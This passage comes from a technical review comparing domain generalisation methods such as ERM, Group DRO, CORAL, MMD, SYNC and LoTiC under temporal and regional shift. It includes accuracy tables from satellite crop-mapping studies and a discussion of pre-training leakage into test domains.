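He and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but their results on traffic-camera images suggest a cause. MMD scored 30.2%, 92.7%, 56.4% and 39.1% in the first four test periods. AndMask, a very different method that updates a parameter only when the domains' gradients agree, scored 30.0%, 92.7%, 56.2% and 39.1%. The two also stayed within one point of each other in the other six periods. Two such different methods would probably not match this closely unless both networks gave nearly every image the same label. Their accuracy would then roughly equal the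 share of images with that label, which can vary widely between periods. AndMask and MMD also have the two lowest averages on the news data, so MMD may have been giving nearly every article the same label there too.

A weak signal makes this kind of collapse more likely. With two equally common classes, fully collapsed features leave a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, as they do under CORAL. A model that is right 66% of the time, and always reports 66% confidence, has a loss of

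$$-0.66\ln 0.66-0.34\ln 0.34\approx 0.64$$

Keeping the features informative therefore lowers the prediction loss by only about 0.05. If this adds more than 0.05 to the weighted MMD penalty, the total loss is lower when all the features collapse to one point. But a weak signal can't be the whole explanation, because on electricity data ERM scored only 71.0% and MMD still scored 70.9%.

MMD was also within half a point of ERM on school portraits, so the 51.3% looks more like the result of a failed training run or a badly chosen penalty than evidence that MMD generally does poorly under temporal shift.

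### Methods that model the drift

Other methods try to learn how the data or the model changes from one period to the next. In the trend example, they would learn that the slope rises by 0.2 a year. SYNC, proposed by He and colleagues, separates an input's static features from its evolving ones. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one period to the next, predicts how the evolving features will change. Another part of the model represents changes in the relation between features and label. SDE-EDG, an earlier method in the same comparison, describes the changes as continuous random paths.

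| Average accuracy in later periods (%) | ERM | CORAL | MMD | SDE-EDG | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Traffic cameras | 66.3 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| Electricity supply | 71.0 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| News popularity | 65.9 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

SYNC averages 73.1% over all seven datasets, against 63.9% for ERM. Most of that lead comes from two artificial datasets with regular drift, where SYNC beat ERM by 34.8 and 13.1 points. On the four datasets in the table, its average lead is 2.3 points, and on news popularity it scored slightly below ERM.

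SYNC also uses information that ERM lacks. It updates its internal state with the unlabelled inputs from each test period before it predicts the next. This may explain part of its lead, so the comparison with ERM, CORAL and MMD isn't quite equal.

A newer method, LoTiC, models drift in the parameters of a large pre-trained network. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, leave the original weights fixed and add a change that depends on the time $t$:

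$$\Delta W(t)=B\,F_t\,A,\qquad F_t=\exp(tM)$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are the same for all periods. Only the small matrix $F_t$ changes, and $M$ determines how it changes at each step. To predict for a future year, a developer enters a later value of $t$. This assumes that the drift is exponential. In one dimension, that means growth by a constant factor each year, so slopes of 1.0 and 1.4 two years apart imply a slope of about 1.66 in the next year, close to the true 1.6. But if the real trend is a straight line, the slope three years after that is 2.2, while the exponential predicts about 2.74.

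The next table gives LoTiC's error rates on three Wild-Time tasks (lower is better). Year-by-year fine-tuning continues training on each period in order, ending with the most recent.

| Error in later years (%) | ERM | Year-by-year fine-tuning | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits, DINOv2-B image model | 13.8 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| News, Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | 30.7 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| News, LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
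| Preprints, Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 53.2 | 54.5 | 48.4 |
| Preprints, LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

LoTiC has a lower error than ERM in every row, although the gain on news with LLaMA-3 is only 0.3 points. Its error depends heavily on the assumed form of drift. On school portraits, the exponential form had an error of 9.3%, but a recurrent version had 12.9%, which is worse than fine-tuning year by year. These results are evidence that order can be useful, but the paper doesn't compare LoTiC with Group DRO, CORAL or MMD.

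### Retraining on recent data

Recent labels give a model direct evidence of the current relation between input and outcome, without any assumption about the trend. But using only recent data means training on fewer examples. In the trend example, suppose each year has $n$ examples and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected excess errors in the test year are then roughly

$$\text{last year only: }0.04+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{all three years: }0.16+\frac{\sigma^2}{3n}$$

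Using only the last year's data is better if the number of examples per year, $n$, is greater than about $5.6\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. That threshold is about 50 examples a year for a variance of 9 and about 560 for a variance of 100.

Cai and colleagues trained models on artificial data with only 200 examples per period, where the inputs rotate by 18 degrees from one period to the next. Training on the last period alone reduced the error from 18.5% to 12.7% on a simple task with two clouds of points. But it raised the error from 20.0% to 45.9% on images of handwritten digits, because 200 images are too few to learn ten digits well.

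Real data show the same conflict between using recent data and using more data. In Wild-Time, year-by-year fine-tuning beat ERM by 4.4 points on preprints but trailed it by 9.9 points on land use. This is probably because schools and airports change little in appearance over a few years, so old images remain useful and a network that forgets them loses accuracy.

A developer can also keep the old data but give them less weight. With weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 on the three years in the trend example, ERM fits a slope of about 1.29, and its excess error in the test year falls from 0.16 to 0.10. If Group DRO starts from these weights, it raises the weight of the oldest year until the slope is back at 1.2.

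## Does a large pre-trained model change the comparison?

Changing the pre-trained network usually affects accuracy at new sites more than switching from ordinary training (ERM) to Group DRO, CORAL or MMD. A pre-trained network, or backbone, has already learned general features from a very large dataset, and developers adapt it to their own task with far fewer labels. Even the best pre-trained features can fail in a new country or lose accuracy in an unusual year. The direct evidence is limited because several of the most recent studies of these networks tested none of the three methods.

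### Frozen and fine-tuned features

Developers can freeze the backbone and train only a new classifier on its features, or fine-tune it, which means training all its parameters further. If it is frozen, each input's feature vector $z$ is fixed. A CORAL or MMD penalty on $z$ is then a constant with no gradient, so it can only act on layers added after the backbone. Suppose the only added layer is a linear classifier with score $w\cdot z$. For hospitals A and B, CORAL's penalty on the score is

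$$\big(w\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B)\big)^2+\big(w^\top(C_A-C_B)\,w\big)^2$$

which discourages the classifier from using directions in which the hospitals differ. If they differ only in the mean of the first feature, by 2, the penalty is $4w_1^2$, an L2 penalty on one weight.

Group DRO needs only the losses, so it can still reweight the classifier's training. With a linear classifier and the usual cross-entropy loss, the problem is convex and the theoretical guarantees apply. A linear classifier on 1,024 features usually can't fit 20,000 training images perfectly, so the group weights still affect the classifier even without a very strong L2 penalty. If there are only a few hundred images, the classifier can often fit them perfectly, and the weights then lose most of their influence.

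If developers fine-tune the backbone, all three methods work as before but start from better features. Freezing the backbone can lower accuracy substantially. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared freezing with fine-tuning, using ERM and a ResNet50. On the four wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, accuracy averaged 37.6% with a frozen backbone and 48.1% with fine-tuning.

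### Backbone against method

In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained 1,330 models to measure the effects of pre-training and data augmentation. They fine-tuned seven backbones on five datasets, using ERM, Group DRO and CORAL but not MMD. The backbones were ResNet50s and vision transformers (ViTs), all small by today's standards. All the methods in the table used data augmentation, and the first three columns of scores are averages over the seven backbones.

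| Task and measure | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO | ERM, worst to best backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (%) | 82.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 76.3 to 88.5 |
| Land use, worst-region accuracy (%) | 36.6 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 34.5 to 39.1 |
| Tumour detection, accuracy (%) | 91.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 85.5 to 93.9 |
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 18.0 | 28.4 to 40.9 |
| DomainNet, accuracy (%) | 45.8 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 40.9 to 49.8 |

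Changing one thing at a time gives a fairer comparison than a range over seven backbones, which is bound to be wide. Pre-training the same ResNet50 on 14.2 million images instead of 1.3 million raised ERM's score on the wildlife camera data from 32.2 to 40.9. Switching from ERM to CORAL with the smaller pre-training set raised the score only to 33.4.

Waterbirds is the exception, as Group DRO beat ERM with every backbone even though ERM already sampled the groups equally. Its lead was still about four points with the two backbones pre-trained on the larger dataset. Better features therefore don't remove the benefit of Group DRO when a known shortcut fails in a small, labelled group.

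On the wildlife cameras, Group DRO fell further behind ERM than in the original WILDS experiments, where the gap was about seven points. Group DRO scored 24.0 with its best backbone, which was lower than ERM's score with its worst. One would expect this if the group weights concentrate on a few cameras with noisy labels, since better features can't correct the labels.

CORAL beat ERM on the cameras with six of the seven backbones, by about 1.5 points on average. That lead is about two standard errors if each backbone counts as one comparison. This is stronger evidence for CORAL than the three WILDS runs, but ERM used ordinary shuffled batches here, so CORAL's way of sampling cameras may explain part of the lead. CORAL's average for tumour detection is less reliable because three of its seven scores exactly match those of another method in the study, including the standard deviations, which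 suggests a copying error. With the other four backbones, CORAL averaged 92.1% and ERM 91.2%.

No backbone was best on every dataset. A ViT pre-trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images gave ERM its best score on land use and its worst on the cameras. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising animals depends more on the object categories in the pre-training labels, while tissue and satellite images have detail throughout and no single main object.

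The effect of augmentation also depended on the task. In tumour detection, ERM with the default network reached 91.8% when trained with mixup, which uses weighted averages of two images and of their labels. This was almost ten points more than with ordinary augmentation. But averaged over the seven backbones, mixup was no better than ordinary augmentation, so good pre-training may provide much of the same benefit. On the wildlife camera images, neither kind of augmentation raised the default network's score by more than a point.

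### Do the rankings survive a change of backbone?

Yu and colleagues compared all three methods on two self-supervised backbones, which were pre-trained on images without category labels. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, alongside older results for a ResNet50 pre-trained on labelled images.

| Backbone | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, labelled images | 69.6 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 65.8 |
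| ResNet50, self-supervised | 65.7 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| ViT, self-supervised | 71.8 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 67.0 |

CORAL beat ERM by 1.3 and 2.1 points with the first two backbones, but by only 0.1 with the third, a ViT that was the most accurate of the three. One ViT is too little evidence to conclude that stronger networks make CORAL unnecessary. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over training, beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points with all three backbones.

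MMD's low average with the ViT comes from two datasets, on which it trailed ERM by 14.0 and 9.9 points. On the other three, it was within a point of ERM. Yu and colleagues had to reduce MMD's penalty weights tenfold because the training loss did not fall otherwise. With the weaker penalties and the self-supervised ResNet50, MMD matched ERM on DomainNet at 39.3%, up from 23.4% in the older results. This suggests that overly strong penalties caused much of the earlier failure, although other settings also changed.

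The domains in these five datasets are image styles, photo collections and backgrounds. Yu and colleagues left Terra Incognita out of this comparison because its results varied too much between runs, so the table provides no direct evidence about new sites.

### Group DRO on frozen satellite models

Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026), in *FairRSFM*, tested Group DRO on three foundation models for satellite images, Prithvi-EO-2.0, SatMAE and DOFA. A foundation model is a large pre-trained model intended for many tasks. The researchers froze all three models and trained only the layers on top. They used each image's coordinates to assign it to one of six groups, each a broad type of biome such as desert or seasonal forest.

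The next table shows the score in the worst biome for ERM and Group DRO. The two classification tasks use macro F1, and the two mapping tasks use mean intersection over union (mIoU). mIoU is the area that both the predicted and true maps assign to a class, divided by the area that either map assigns to it, averaged over classes.

| Worst-biome score, ERM → Group DRO | Prithvi-EO-2.0 | SatMAE | DOFA |
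|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, land cover | 83.7 → 84.3 | 74.5 → 89.7 | 79.9 → 87.6 |
| BigEarthNet, several land covers per image | 46.1 → 46.8 | 41.3 → 41.5 | 37.9 → 38.7 |
| MMEarth20K, land-cover maps | 33.8 → 37.2 | 30.8 → 31.7 | 27.6 → 28.2 |
| Crop-type maps | 18.5 → 19.1 | 18.1 → 18.4 | 19.9 → 19.2 |

Group DRO raised the worst-biome score in 11 of 12 cases, but the median gain was only 0.7 points. The two largest gains were on EuroSAT, where the weakest biome has 25 test images, so a few images can change its score a lot. The spread across the three repeated runs doesn't measure this uncertainty because they all use the same test images.

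The 3.4-point gain for Prithvi on MMEarth20K is more convincing because every biome there has at least 113 test images. Group DRO raised the score in deserts from 35.3 to 40.3 and lowered it in the other five biomes by 0.1 to 3.0 points. Average performance often fell too. With DOFA on BigEarthNet, the average dropped from 47.7 to 43.0 while the score in the worst biome rose by 0.8. With Prithvi on EuroSAT, however, the average rose from 91.0 to 94.1.

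Hossain and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of reweighting, which started with weights inversely proportional to group size and adjusted them after each pass through the data according to validation scores. It gave a higher worst-biome score than Group DRO in eight of the 12 cases and practically tied in a ninth. This may be because validation scores show poor generalisation that training losses may not show.

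Hossain and colleagues tested a relative of CORAL, but not CORAL itself or MMD. This method makes the biomes' average features equal and removes the directions in which those averages differed. With Prithvi, it raised the worst-biome score on BigEarthNet from 46.1 to 50.3 but lowered the score on MMEarth20K from 33.8 to 30.6. The features of a desert and a forest differ partly because their land cover differs, so removing the difference can remove information about the label.

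Every biome in the test data also appears in training, so the study tests performance under subpopulation shift. It doesn't show how Group DRO would perform in an unfamiliar biome.

### Video, sound and text

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. Most of the tasks used pre-trained backbones. They compared ERM with eight methods designed for several kinds of input, but not with Group DRO, CORAL or MMD. They conclude that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently best.

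That conclusion is somewhat harsher than their results justify. One of the methods, MOOSA, beat ERM on average accuracy in all ten comparisons that trained on several domains, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. JAT, the closest of the eight methods to CORAL and MMD, uses an adversarial network to make features look alike across domains. It also beat ERM in all ten, by 1.9 points on average. But the ten comparisons are not independent, because eight of them reuse two datasets with different combinations of inputs.

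The three domains in one of those datasets are different kitchens, so it tests a change of place. With video, sound and motion as inputs, ERM recognised 63.0% of actions in a new kitchen, and the best specialised method recognised 68.1%. A model trained on the new kitchen reached 74.5%.

### New regions and years with modern features

AlphaEarth, a model from Google DeepMind, summarises a year of satellite, climate and other records as 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on these numbers to identify crops in five American counties and in India. They compared these numbers with small sets of hand-designed features, such as how green a field is over the season.

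| Test, macro F1 from 0 to 1 | AlphaEarth | Best hand-designed set |
|---|---|---|
| Same American fields, two later years | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| New American county | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Trained in the US, tested in India | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Trained in India, tested in the US | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The tests cover different crops, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but performance clearly collapses between continents. In one run, the classifier trained on US data labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize. The features also covered a different-sized area around each field in the two regions, which may have contributed.

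Goyal and colleagues didn't test any of the three methods. They rescaled each region's features to mean zero and variance one, which aligns the variances across regions, as CORAL does, but not the correlations between features. AlphaEarth's scores did not improve. Local labels helped much more. A classifier trained on only 50 Indian fields per crop scored 0.64, and adding the American data lowered this to 0.50. Training on more regions also helped. Accuracy in a new American county rose from 0.49 with one training county to 0.83 with four.

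In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) predicted maize yields on 6,404 fields in five African countries using frozen features from an earlier Prithvi model. When the fields were split at random regardless of country, the best model explained 30% of the variance in yields. When one country was held out at a time, every model did slightly worse than predicting the average yield. Hand-designed features gave almost the same results.

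Differences between the countries' average yields account for about 27% of the variance, so a model could achieve most of the 30% just by recognising the country. Adjei did not try any method for reducing the shift. Group DRO's guarantee would not have covered Rwanda, the hardest case, because its average yield is higher than that of any of the other four countries, and therefore higher than that of any mixture of them.

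Changes between years can also be difficult for modern models. Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026), in *SwissCrop25*, mapped 65 Swiss crop classes, holding out each year from 2021 to 2025 in turn. Galileo, a foundation model for satellite data, reached an mIoU of 30.4% with fine-tuning and at most 20.6% when frozen. TSViT, a network designed for mapping crops, reached 48.1%. Giving TSViT the accumulated warmth at each image's date, which Galileo's design did not allow, raised its score by 10.7 points and accounted for most of its lead. This input helps because crops develop earlier in a warm year. Even with it, TSViT's worst year was 2024, which had an unusually warm winter.

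The places in this test are the same from year to year, so it isolates temporal shift from spatial shift. Lauber and colleagues did not test Group DRO, CORAL or MMD. The gain from adding temperature shows how useful it can be to give a model the cause of a shift as an input, and none of the three methods does this.

A model whose accuracy drops less in a new region can still be the worse choice. Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, predicted soybean yields in the American Midwest for the following year. The pre-trained model's error rose from 10.2 to 11.6 bushels per acre when its training data came from other regions. A much smaller network's error rose more, from 6.2 to 9.8, but was lower in both cases. This study didn't test Group DRO, CORAL or MMD either. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations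 with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that measures such losses across regions, periods and sensors and would be a good place to test the three methods.

### Has the model already seen the test domain?

A backbone's pre-training data, such as millions of web photographs or satellite images of the whole world, may include examples from the test domain. If they do, the test no longer measures domain generalisation.

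Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this in ResNet50s pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On Office-Home, the frozen backbone did better than the one fine-tuned on the available domains, scoring 67.9% against 65.5%. Freezing tended to do best on test domains that resembled ImageNet. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs, the frozen backbone scored 45.9% and the fine-tuned one 77.1%. With the self-supervised ResNet50, freezing no longer helped on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues conclude that labelled pre-training can leak information about the test domain, and they recommend self-supervised backbones for comparing methods.

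Their results show that much of the accuracy on ordinary photographs comes from pre-training. The results are weaker evidence of a leak because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. They also found that rankings of ten methods on self-supervised backbones had correlations of about 0.6 with rankings on networks without pre-training, compared with 0.26 for backbones pre-trained with labels. With only ten methods, even 0.6 could be due to chance.

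Contamination affects ERM as well as the other methods, so it doesn't automatically favour any of them. But it can hide a real difference between methods if the backbone already performs well on the test domain. It can also favour a method that keeps the features close to their pre-trained state.

If a satellite model was pre-trained on unlabelled images of the test county, the test may still be a realistic guide to deployment, because satellites will also have photographed the counties where the model is used next. Pre-training on labels from the test county is a more serious problem. AlphaEarth's training sources include land-cover records, and Goyal and colleagues took their American crop labels from a government map. They did not check whether the records and the map overlap, so the score of 0.83 in new counties may be too high.

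Pre-training makes it harder to keep information about later years out of a test on those years. A backbone trained on images up to 2023 may already have features suited to the weather and sensors of 2022, even if the developer trains the classifier only on labels up to 2021. A model used to predict next year won't have that advantage. A strict test therefore needs data from after both the backbone's training period and the last labelled year.
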